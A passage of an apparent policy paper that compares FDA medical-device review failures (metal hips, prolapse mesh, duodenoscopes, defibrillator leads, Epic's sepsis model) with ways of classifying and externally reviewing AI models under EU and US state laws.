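The UK's device regulator told Cohen that studies before sale may be too small and short to catch such problems. Data on the ASR hip give this some support. In 2007 the Australian joint registry, which records hip replacements and any later operations to replace them (revisions), found that surgeons had revised 5.16% of ASR hips within two years, compared with a normal rate of about 2%. A trial would need roughly 540 patients in each group, all followed for two years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Blood tests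 might have given an earlier sign. In data that a DePuy engineer presented in 2007, 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised metal levels after two years. But a reviewer would have had to decide what those levels meant, and in its 2016 final order on metal-on-metal hips, FDA still found too little evidence to link them firmly to patient outcomes. A two-year clinical study would probably have raised serious doubts about the XL, but it is less certain that FDA would have refused the device.

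Patients were already having revision surgery when the warnings began. Tony Nargol, an English surgeon whom DePuy had persuaded to switch to the ASR, reopened the hips of patients with groin pain in 2007 and found that the surrounding muscle was gone. Someone at DePuy blamed surgical technique in an internal email. Stephen Graves, who directed the Australian registry, found that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rate as those who did few, which suggested that the device was at fault. By his account, the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009.

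DePuy recalled the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and worldwide in August 2010, after selling more than 93,000. The British registry had found that surgeons revised 13% of XLs within five years, over four times the rate for hip replacements generally. DePuy told Cohen that it made the recall "at the appropriate time" given the information it had. FDA recorded the device's design as the cause. The second order came in February 2016, 29 years after FDA had put the hips in class III, and gave makers until 18 May to file PMAs.

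### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops and presses into the vagina. A surgeon can repair it with the patient's own tissue, or reinforce the repair with synthetic mesh placed through the vaginal wall. Surgeons had long used similar mesh to repair hernias. FDA put surgical mesh in class II in 1988, and from 1992 it cleared more than 100 meshes for prolapse under the same classification, according to its *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016). Makers could get clearance without clinical trials, as Zargar and Carr point out in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018).

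Scientific American's *4 Medical Implants That Escaped FDA Scrutiny* explains that prolapse mesh went into a different part of the body than the earlier hernia mesh, through a different kind of operation. FDA could have called this a new intended use, but it treated prolapse as another use for a familiar material. Nobody had to show before sale that women did better with the mesh than without it.

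Critics often illustrate the prolapse case with the ProteGen sling, a Boston Scientific mesh that the company recalled in 1999 after complaints of pain, infection and injury. Johnson & Johnson later faced hundreds of lawsuits over another mesh, which FDA had cleared because of its similarity to ProteGen. The story is a fair criticism of the 510(k), but it doesn't quite fit the prolapse case, because ProteGen treated urinary incontinence and FDA's later reclassification did not cover incontinence slings. FDA also could not have known about the recall if it cleared the second mesh before 1999. Even a clearance after the recall could have been lawful, because a voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. The rule's weakness is that a predicate's recall doesn't automatically prompt FDA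 to re-examine devices it cleared by comparison with that predicate.

The harm became known through complaints. In 2008 FDA announced that serious complications were rare. Over the next two years there were thousands of complaints, about five times as many as before, and in July 2011 FDA changed its description to "not rare". The 2008 announcement may have caused some of the increase, since publicity encourages people to report. Reports about all devices were also growing by about 15% a year, but that would explain a rise of only a third over two years. The mesh could wear through the wall of the vagina or bladder and cause burning and pain. In one study, 15% of women treated with it had complications, and the mesh worked no better than other repairs.

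A fuller review would have been more likely to catch this fault than the other three. At a 15% complication rate, a trial of 100 women would produce about 15 cases, enough for any reviewer to notice, and the obvious comparison was with a repair that surgeons already knew how to do. The FDA later asked for at least a year of results before approval and two to four more years of follow-up afterward.

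Even so, the evidence against mesh was less conclusive than the lawsuits suggest. Boston Scientific maintained that mesh was safe and effective. When eight commenters asked FDA to ban, recall or suspend it, the agency refused, partly because mesh might help selected women with severe or recurrent prolapse. FDA held that nobody had established the safety or effectiveness of mesh for this use. That was enough to put it in class III, but the agency needed stronger evidence of harm for a ban or a mandatory recall.

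Reclassifying the mesh took years:

- **September 2011:** An advisory panel concluded that special controls could not give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and recommended class III.
- **January 2012:** FDA began ordering makers to study the meshes already on sale.
- **May 2014:** FDA proposed two orders, one to move prolapse mesh to class III and one to require PMAs for it.
- **January 2016:** FDA made both orders final on the same day, so the mesh didn't sit in class III without a PMA requirement as the metal hips had.
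- **July 2018:** The deadline for PMA applications arrived. The statute gave makers 30 months, and FDA told a commenter who wanted the requirement to apply at once that it had no power to shorten this.
- **April 2019:** FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh, because they had not shown reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective.

The orders covered only mesh that surgeons place through the vagina to treat prolapse, the one use of the material that FDA had found to be in the wrong class. Hernia mesh, incontinence slings and prolapse mesh placed through the abdomen kept their old classification.

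### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that a doctor passes through a patient's mouth and stomach to treat blockages in the ducts of the liver and pancreas. Hospital staff clean and disinfect the scope between patients. If the cleaning fails, it can carry bacteria from one patient to the next.

Olympus sold a model, the TJF-Q180V, with a sealed channel near its tip. According to Newmarker, an editor at a trade magazine for device makers, FDA disclosed in early 2015 that this model had reached the market without a 510(k) clearance. In the usual account, Olympus had decided that its redesign was too minor to need a new submission. The missing clearance is well established, and the rest of the account is consistent with the rule, which has a maker first judge whether a change to a cleared device is significant enough to file. If the maker decides it isn't, FDA may not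 learn of the change.

Such a misjudgement isn't necessarily dishonest or harmful. From 2006 Edwards Lifesciences supplied a modified ring for repairing heart valves, and surgeons implanted it in more than 100 people without FDA clearance. Patients reported no major complaints. Scientific American reports that FDA decided the company should have applied for clearance but had made an "honest attempt" to interpret the regulations. FDA cleared the ring in 2009.

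The duodenoscope did far more damage, and the FDA heard about it late. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016) summarises an investigation by the minority staff of a Senate committee. At least 195 patients in US hospitals caught infections between the first known American outbreak in 2012 and the FDA's first warning to hospitals about the device on 19 February 2015. The warning came after the newspaper reported an outbreak at a Los Angeles hospital that infected seven patients, three of whom died. At least 16 hospitals had outbreaks, and none appeared to have properly filed the report that federal rules require.

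The same investigation counted at least 250 infected patients worldwide in 25 incidents involving closed-channel duodenoscopes in general. *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2016) described an FDA document that pointed to a larger total.

Olympus had reason to know about the problem earlier. According to FDA, the company failed to file adequate reports on infections linked to this model in Europe in 2012 and 2013. Olympus pleaded guilty to three criminal counts, and the court fined it $80 million.

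It is hard to say whether a 510(k) review before sale would have prevented the infections. The best evidence that it would have is that Olympus issued new cleaning instructions, which it had validated by testing, when FDA finally reviewed the scope. A reviewer who asked for such tests at the start might have found that the original instructions were inadequate. But FDA also ordered other makers, Fujifilm and Pentax, to study their duodenoscopes, which suggests that the problem went beyond one unreviewed redesign. A 510(k) would also have compared the new scope with an older one, and if the older one was hard to clean too, the comparison might have reassured the reviewer. FDA let Olympus keep selling the scope during the late review, even though it already knew about the outbreaks.

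The missing injury reports probably mattered more than the missing clearance. If the hospitals and Olympus had reported the first infections promptly, FDA could have warned other hospitals two years earlier.

### The Medtronic Sprint Fidelis lead

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Both functions depend on a *lead*, a wire that runs from the device into the heart and flexes with the body for years. If the lead breaks, the defibrillator may deliver painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver one that the patient needs.

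Defibrillator leads are class III devices, and FDA required a PMA for them. But Medtronic submitted the Sprint Fidelis lead as a supplement to an existing approval, according to FDA's *CDRH FOIA Electronic Reading Room*. Dubin and colleagues note that such supplements often rest on weak clinical data or none, and that over time they can turn the original into a different device. The class was right, but the supplement route didn't require Medtronic to prove the new lead's safety from the beginning.

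Doctors liked the Fidelis lead because it was thin. NEJM Clinician (2007) reports that Medtronic launched it in March 2005 and that it soon became the company's best-selling defibrillator lead. By March 2007 doctors were reporting fractures. The Fidelis wasn't failing more often than other leads at that point, but it was breaking in an unusual place, close to the tip.

Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis defibrillator lead on 15 October 2007. The company's letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported about 268,000 leads implanted worldwide, 665 confirmed fractures among returned leads, and five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed. FDA put the number implanted in the United States at 172,000 and gave the recall its most serious classification, Class I.

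The failure looks more obvious now than it did in the data Medtronic had then:

| Lead and source of data | Still working after 30 months | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint Fidelis, Medtronic's long-term study | 97.7% | 94.7% to 99.0% |
| Sprint Fidelis, 25,000 leads monitored remotely | 97.7% | 96.9% to 98.3% |
| Sprint Quattro, an existing Medtronic lead | 99.1% | 98.3% to 99.5% |

Medtronic wrote that the difference between the two leads was not yet statistically significant but probably would be if the failures continued at the same rate. If the Fidelis went on sale in March 2005, only the earliest patients could have had one for 30 months. The company also warned that figures based on returned leads made the Fidelis look more reliable than it was, because doctors don't return every broken lead.

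A full PMA with a clinical trial would probably have missed the fault. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2.3% failure rate from a 0.9% one, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group, followed for 30 months, which is about as long as the Fidelis was on sale. A tougher laboratory bending test of the thin wire might have caught the fault, but only if someone had thought to bend the wire where it later broke.

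A copy of an FDA record, *P920015 S037*, shows that on 15 May 2007, two months after Medtronic first told doctors about the fractures, the company applied to strengthen the lead's connector at the defibrillator end. FDA approved the change in 49 days, as another supplement. The change is not good evidence that the company and FDA already knew the lead was defective, because according to Medtronic's letter, 90% of the fractures it had found were in two other places.

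The physician William Maisel saw the recall as the latest case in which companies and the FDA had failed to give doctors and patients adequate information about possible safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Recent Medical Device Recall Indicates Need for Patient Protections, NEJM Commentary Says*.

Stopping sales did nothing for patients who already had the lead. Medtronic and its panel of outside doctors advised against removing working leads as a precaution, because published studies found that between 1.4% and 7.3% of removals led to death or emergency-type surgery. At those rates, removing all 268,000 leads would have caused between about 3,800 and 19,600 such complications. Most patients had to keep the lead and rely on their defibrillator to detect a fracture.

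### Causes of wrong classification

The four devices took the wrong route for different reasons, and a stricter review would not have helped equally in each case.

| Cause | Example | What went wrong | Would fuller review before sale have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provisional classification that nobody finished | ASR XL hip | FDA chose class III in 1987 but didn't require PMAs until 2016 | Probably, given two years of follow-up |
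| An old design put to a new use | Prolapse mesh | FDA cleared the new use in the class it had set for the material | Very probably |
| A maker that judged its own change | Duodenoscope | The redesigned scope reached the market without FDA review | Unclear |
| Harm that appeared late | Sprint Fidelis lead | Fractures emerged over years, after FDA had accepted the lead as a modification | Probably not |

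Only the mesh was in the wrong class. FDA had already put the hip and the lead in its highest class, and the new version of the scope bypassed review altogether. A regulator could classify every product correctly and still let dangerous ones through if it left a temporary route open or let the maker decide what counts as a new product.

These causes also overlap. The hip's failures took about two years to appear, and the Fidelis was both a modified device and a late failure. Late harm differs from the other three causes because it can occur even when everyone follows a good routing rule. A regulator can write a deadline into a provisional rule or require makers to report every change, but a reviewer can't detect fractures that haven't happened yet. The hip's faults were discovered sooner than they might have been because Australia kept a registry, while the scope's faults went unreported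 for years.

Each of these causes could arise with AI. A law might let developers keep releasing models under interim rules until a regulator writes permanent ones, and the interim could last for decades, as it did for hip implants. A developer could decide, as Olympus did, that an update is too small to report. New uses may be harder to control for AI than they were for mesh. A mesh maker had to ask FDA for permission to sell its product for prolapse, which gave the agency a chance to object. Users of a general-purpose model find new uses themselves, often without the developer knowing, so a regulator may have no application to examine.

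## Choosing what to classify: uses, models, capabilities or companies

Device law classifies a product by its intended use, so FDA could move prolapse mesh to class III and leave hernia mesh where it was, although the material was much the same. A general-purpose AI model is hard to classify this way because people use the same model to draft letters, rank job applicants, write software and ask about viruses, and its developer need not name any of these as its purpose.

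Lawmakers have found four ways to classify AI. They can classify the products that companies build from a model, since each product usually has a stated use. They can classify models by the computing power used to train them or by their capabilities. Or they can classify the companies that develop the models.

### Uses

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for software that is a medical device in its own right, such as a program that reads scans. The matrix puts each program in one of four categories, with IV the highest risk, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the decision about the patient depends on the program's output.

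| Patient's condition | Program diagnoses or treats | Program drives the clinician's decision | Program informs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A regulator can assign a program to a category from its description, before anyone has tested it, but the maker writes that description. If the maker says the program only informs doctors, when in practice doctors do whatever it suggests, the program usually drops one category without any change to its code.

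The EU's AI Act is the broadest law that classifies AI by use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* describe two ways a system can be high-risk under the Act. The first applies to AI that is a product already regulated by other EU laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The AI is high-risk if that product must go to an outside assessor. For medical devices, the result therefore depends on the device class. Software that is a class I device, whose maker may declare conformity alone, is not high-risk by this route.

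The second way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must assess a high-risk system before sale.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
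| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider |
| AI in products under other EU laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require |

A system that ranks job applicants is therefore "high-risk", but only its maker has to assess it before sale. Biometrics is the only one of the eight listed areas where external review can be required. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven, but it must consider how well internal evaluation is working and whether the notified bodies that would do the assessments have enough capacity.

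Makers of biometric systems may not get a choice either, because it depends on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the others are still missing when the rules begin to apply, biometric systems will have to go to a notified body unless the Commission issues its own specifications. US law treats new types of medical device similarly.

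None of these assessment duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also confirmed that manufacturers of regulated products don't need an outside assessor just because they have added high-risk AI. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Congress made a similar concession for devices already on sale in 1976, but the EU's is narrower. It covers only the same type and model of system, and a competitor can't use an old system as a predicate.

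Under the AI Act, the provider largely decides what a system is for. The Act's definition of "intended purpose", quoted by the law firm Freshfields, covers the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a provider could not avoid the high-risk rules with one sentence in its terms of service. The provider of a multi-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. But a provider that did this would be outside the high-risk rules, even if some customers then used its model to rank job applicants.

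A customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, a small recruitment firm could be responsible for assessing a model it didn't build, without any right to the developer's help.

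A provider can also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document this judgement before sale and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. Olympus made a similar judgement about its redesigned duodenoscope, and FDA learned of it only later. With registration, the regulator can at least see that a provider has made such a decision.

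### The Epic sepsis model

Classifying by use doesn't help if the law excludes a risky product. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis is a critical condition, so the model would fall in category II of the international matrix if it informs doctors' decisions and category III if it drives them. Epic sold it without FDA review. A 2016 US law had excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, on conditions that include letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves. It is doubtful that Epic's model met that condition, since it was proprietary and outside researchers complained that it was opaque.

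According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

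Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. The researchers thought this imprecise and of little use to a doctor, but Epic hadn't falsified anything. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of them as saying that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". A company can evaluate its own product honestly and still get a flattering result, because it chooses the definition of success. An external reviewer who only checked Epic's calculations would have missed the problem with how it defined sepsis.

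Even the 0.63 came from one hospital system. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. By then more than half of US hospitals were using it. A reviewer who had tested it at one hospital before sale might have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well it would work at another.

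In October 2022, after the Michigan study, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, adopted a different definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to tune the model to their own patients. The nine-hospital data end before that report, so they provide little information about the revised version. FDA also changed its approach after the study. Its September 2022 guidance treated software that predicts sepsis as a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through De Novo classification. The Epic and Prenosis products have much the same use but came to market by different routes.

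### Models

A rule that classifies models avoids arguments about purpose. The usual measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common estimate is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. With twice as much text, it would take 1.2 × 10^25.

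The second figure is above the EU's threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law uses training compute as a convenient sign of those capabilities and presumes that a model has them once its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

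A provider of such a model must evaluate it and reduce its risks, but needs no approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so classifying by compute allows earlier notice than any test of the finished model. Compute is also hard to hide, because large training runs need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity.

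A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways at once. First, developers keep using more compute. Their use grew more than fourfold a year from 2017 to 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. At that pace, the largest training runs would grow from 10^25 operations to more than 6 × 10^26 in three years, and many unremarkable models would cross the old threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

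Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10^25 operations would take less than 4 × 10^23 three years later, far below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models, but also even more of the capable ones trained with little compute.

A developer can also deliberately stay under the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, by letting a model work longer on each question after training, or by starting from somebody else's model and counting only the extra training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) addresses the last of these by counting the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

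### Capabilities

If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the most direct rule is based on whether it can. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which extra duties begin. It applies regardless of the model's cost or the developer's intentions.

SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes such thresholds. The dangers it covers include a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition virtually identical to those in California and New York.

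But in Illinois each developer defines its own thresholds. This is as if the FDA had let DePuy decide what rate of hip fractures was too high. The developer knows its model best, but it has a reason to set the thresholds just above what the model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, limits that freedom somewhat by naming risks they must consider.

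The EU wrote a capability into law more directly in its 2026 amendments, which ban certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems whose purpose is to produce such material. It also covers systems without reasonable and adequate safeguards if their design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. A general-purpose image generator can therefore be banned even if its provider never intended or advertised this use. The provider may still develop the underlying ability, as long as the released product has adequate safeguards.

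A regulator can check whether a system falls under that ban by trying to make the images. Most other dangerous capabilities are harder to establish. Testers can't safely let a beginner try to release a pathogen with a model's help, so they have to use a substitute test, and a model may do badly on it because they didn't try hard enough. Using capability to decide which models need external review is also circular, because someone must first test a model to find out whether it needs review. Unless an outsider tests every model, the developer does that first test, and a developer that would rather avoid review has little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities.

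### Companies

The fourth option is to classify the developer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 do this in part. They apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and their heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

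The bill that New York's governor signed in December 2025 defined the covered developers by how much they had spent on compute, as Loring explains in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but lawmakers had already agreed to replace that test with one based on revenue. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles FDA registration, which applies to every device maker, including makers of elastic bandages.

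The revenue test determines how much a developer must publish. In Illinois, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois will also require yearly audits of large developers. None of the three laws requires a regulator's approval before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

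Classifying companies by revenue has practical advantages, because accountants already measure revenue and a threshold would spare universities and small firms. Some risks also belong to a company more than to any one model, such as weak security that would let a thief copy every model the company has.

Revenue, though, is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained an extremely capable model would escape the heavier duties if it sold nothing. So would a developer that gave its model away. The tests also use the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can release its most important model before it counts as large. Illinois includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich company can't escape the duties by moving its research into a poor subsidiary, but that doesn't help with the other cases.

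If Rogers is right that lawsuits deter small device companies less than large ones, and the same holds for AI, exempting small developers from review would also remove a check on the companies that lawsuits deter least.

The three state laws impose their full duties only on developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue threshold, so a company below either one avoids those duties. Article 51, by contrast, requires only one of its conditions to be met.

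### An "FDA for AI"

Uses, models, capabilities and companies all come up in proposals for an agency that would approve AI before release, as FDA approves drugs and the riskiest devices. The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017. In 2023 Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied lessons from FDA to large AI models in *Safe Before Sale*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who have publicly supported approval regulation for frontier AI.

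The scheme in *Certified Safe* is based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute would need permission before it began training. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions for its release. *Certified Safe* uses compute as the entry test but acknowledges that compute may not separate the safe models from the rest.

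Critics object that FDA's method depends on intended use. FDA approves a heart valve as safe and effective for replacing a heart valve, so it knows which patients to study, which outcomes to count and which benefits to weigh against the risks. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its reviewer lacks this guidance. "Effective" has no clear meaning for a product that does thousands of things, and no one can test them all. *Certified Safe* acknowledges a version of this difficulty. One of the main challenges it lists is specifying everything that a model must demonstrate before release.

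Approved medical products, like AI models, aren't always used as intended. Doctors may legally use a device for purposes that FDA never reviewed, as some American surgeons did with DePuy's resurfacing hip, and this doesn't make FDA's review of the stated use worthless. The comparison only partly answers the objection to classifying AI by intended use, because doctors have training, a licence to lose and patients they can follow up, while almost anyone can use a general-purpose model for anything.

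It would be better to give the reviewer a narrower question. "Is this model safe?" is too broad to answer, but a reviewer can investigate whether the model gives a beginner substantial help in making a nerve agent, and the answer doesn't depend on what the developer says the model is for. The EU's ban on intimate images shows that legislators can write this kind of rule. However, approval would then show very little about any other danger. A model that passed could still give bad medical advice or discriminate against job applicants, so the agency would have to prevent developers from advertising the result as proof of general safety.

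There would probably be few enough models for an agency to review. *Certified Safe* argues that few companies can afford to train the most capable ones. Even if tens of models a year needed review, FDA has handled a similar number of original PMAs in a year. However, no agency has the decades of experience with AI that FDA has with heart valves.

The objection that AI models are general-purpose therefore rules out having an agency certify a whole model as safe and effective, but it doesn't rule out having the agency check models for a short list of severe dangers and leave particular uses to the regulators of those fields.

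### Matching the unit to the purpose

The use is the right thing to classify when the danger is a bad decision about a person, such as a missed diagnosis or an unfair job rejection. Training-compute thresholds for models would miss many of these products. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and training it took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. The reviewer needs to see how the product performs on the kind of people it will be used on, and Epic's results suggest testing it in more than one place. The EU's list covers many of the right uses, but it requires review by someone outside the company for very few of them.

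A list of uses would not catch models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks or could escape control, because no developer offers a model for those purposes. For these risks, capability should decide whether a model goes to external review, and compute is useful for deciding beforehand which developers must test for dangerous capabilities. If crossing the compute threshold leads only to testing, regulators can set it low, since a harmless model that crosses it would go through one round of tests and not a full review. Regulators also need a way to include capable models that fall below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate such models is one way, and strong results on public benchmarks could be another.

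Company size should affect how much paperwork and money a regulator demands, but not whether a dangerous model gets reviewed. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, smaller providers of high-risk systems may submit simplified technical documentation, but their systems go to the same assessor as anyone else's. For duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security, the company is the natural unit to classify. A size test that included spending on compute would cover well-funded laboratories that have no sales.

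Some products need more than one kind of review. If the developer of a frontier model sold it to hospitals as a sepsis alarm, one reviewer would have to examine the model for dangerous capabilities, and the result would matter for every other product built on it. Another reviewer would have to find out whether the alarm worked on the patients in those hospitals.

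## Choosing the criteria for external review

Once a legislature decides to require external review of models with dangerous capabilities, it has to specify which capabilities count. Frontier models can draft contracts, find flaws in software and explain virology, and reviewers don't have time to examine every ability of every model. A simple cost-benefit rule helps narrow the list. Most of its inputs are unknown, but it shows which facts about a capability matter and how they combine.

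### The decision rule

Let q be the chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability, and H the harm to expect if its developer releases it without noticing. Internal testers miss the danger with probability m_int, so relying on them alone leaves an expected harm of q × m_int × H. If external testers then examine the model as well, the danger gets past everyone with probability m_ext, and the expected harm falls to q × m_ext × H. The review has a cost, C, which includes the reviewers' work, the delay to a useful product and the occasional false alarm over a harmless one. External review is worthwhile when

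q × (m_int − m_ext) × H > C

Even with good tests, external review prevents harm only if someone stops or changes the release when the reviewer finds a danger.

The gap between m_int and m_ext matters as much as q and H, which are the focus of most arguments about AI risk. Suppose internal testers miss 40% of dangerous models. If external testers use different methods and catch half of those, m_ext is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points. If they only rerun the developer's tests, they will miss much the same models and the gap will be close to zero. Rechecking Epic's calculations for its sepsis model would have been this second kind of review.

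This rule underlies the earlier estimate that sending every 510(k) device through a PMA would have cost about $110 million per class I recall. That estimate assumed that the PMA would have prevented every recall. If it had prevented only half of the recalls, a gap of 50 points instead of 100, the average recall would have to involve more than $220 million of harm for the extra review to be worth its cost.

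### Two invented examples

All the figures in this table are invented. In the first example, an update makes a model better at building spreadsheets, and the danger is that it gets some formulas wrong without users noticing. In the second, a model might help a beginner make a pathogen.

| | Spreadsheet skill | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| q | 5% | 2% |
| m_int | 30% | 40% |
| m_ext | 20% | 20% |
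| H | $2 million | $50 billion |
| Harm that external review prevents | $10,000 | $200 million |
| C | $500,000 | $20 million |
| Better route | Internal evaluation | External review |

The $50 billion is an average over everything that might follow the release, including the likely case in which nobody tries to make a pathogen. The second review costs more because it needs specialists and delays the release by weeks. It is still worth ten times its cost, even though the pathogen model is less likely to be dangerous than the spreadsheet model is to be faulty.

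### When q or H is barely known

Regulators don't need to know q to decide about the spreadsheet skill. Even if the formulas were certain to be faulty, a $500,000 review would prevent only $200,000 of harm. When regulators know that the most harm a capability could cause is less than the cost of review, they can leave it to internal evaluation without estimating how likely the harm is.

For the pathogen, the review breaks even when q is 0.2%, so an expert who puts q at 2% and one who puts it at 0.1% would choose different routes. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that q is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. If q is 0.01%, the most likely value, the review prevents $1 million of harm, far less than it costs. But the average value of q is about 0.5%, at which the review prevents about $51 million of harm. The average is the right figure to use because expected harm is proportional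 to q.

Uncertainty about H works the same way. With q back at 2%, the review breaks even when H is $5 billion. If there is an 80% chance that H is $1 billion and a 20% chance that it is $100 billion, the review is worth $4 million in the more likely case and $83 million averaged over both cases.

This reasoning could justify reviewing anything, since a person with enough imagination can always make H larger. To limit this, whoever proposes a capability for review should describe the steps that lead from the capability to the harm. They should also explain what an external tester would find that the developer wouldn't, because speculating about harm doesn't widen the gap between m_int and m_ext.

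A developer shouldn't apply the rule to its own model, because it could reach any answer it liked by choosing a low q. A regulator can apply the rule in advance to kinds of capability and publish the resulting list, much as the FDA classifies types of device instead of individual products. To do that, it needs criteria it can judge without knowing the numbers.

### Severity, irreversibility and slow harm

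The size of H depends first on how bad the harm is. Sorting devices by severity did identify a group with more problems, since the class III devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process had far more than their share of serious recalls.

Harm to outsiders deserves extra weight because customers can't correct it. A company that gets bad spreadsheets from a model can switch models or sue. The victims of an attack planned with a model's help aren't its customers, and the damage could exceed what even a large developer could pay. Device law offers few parallels, since a faulty device mostly hurts the patient who has it. The closest is the duodenoscope, which spread infections between patients.

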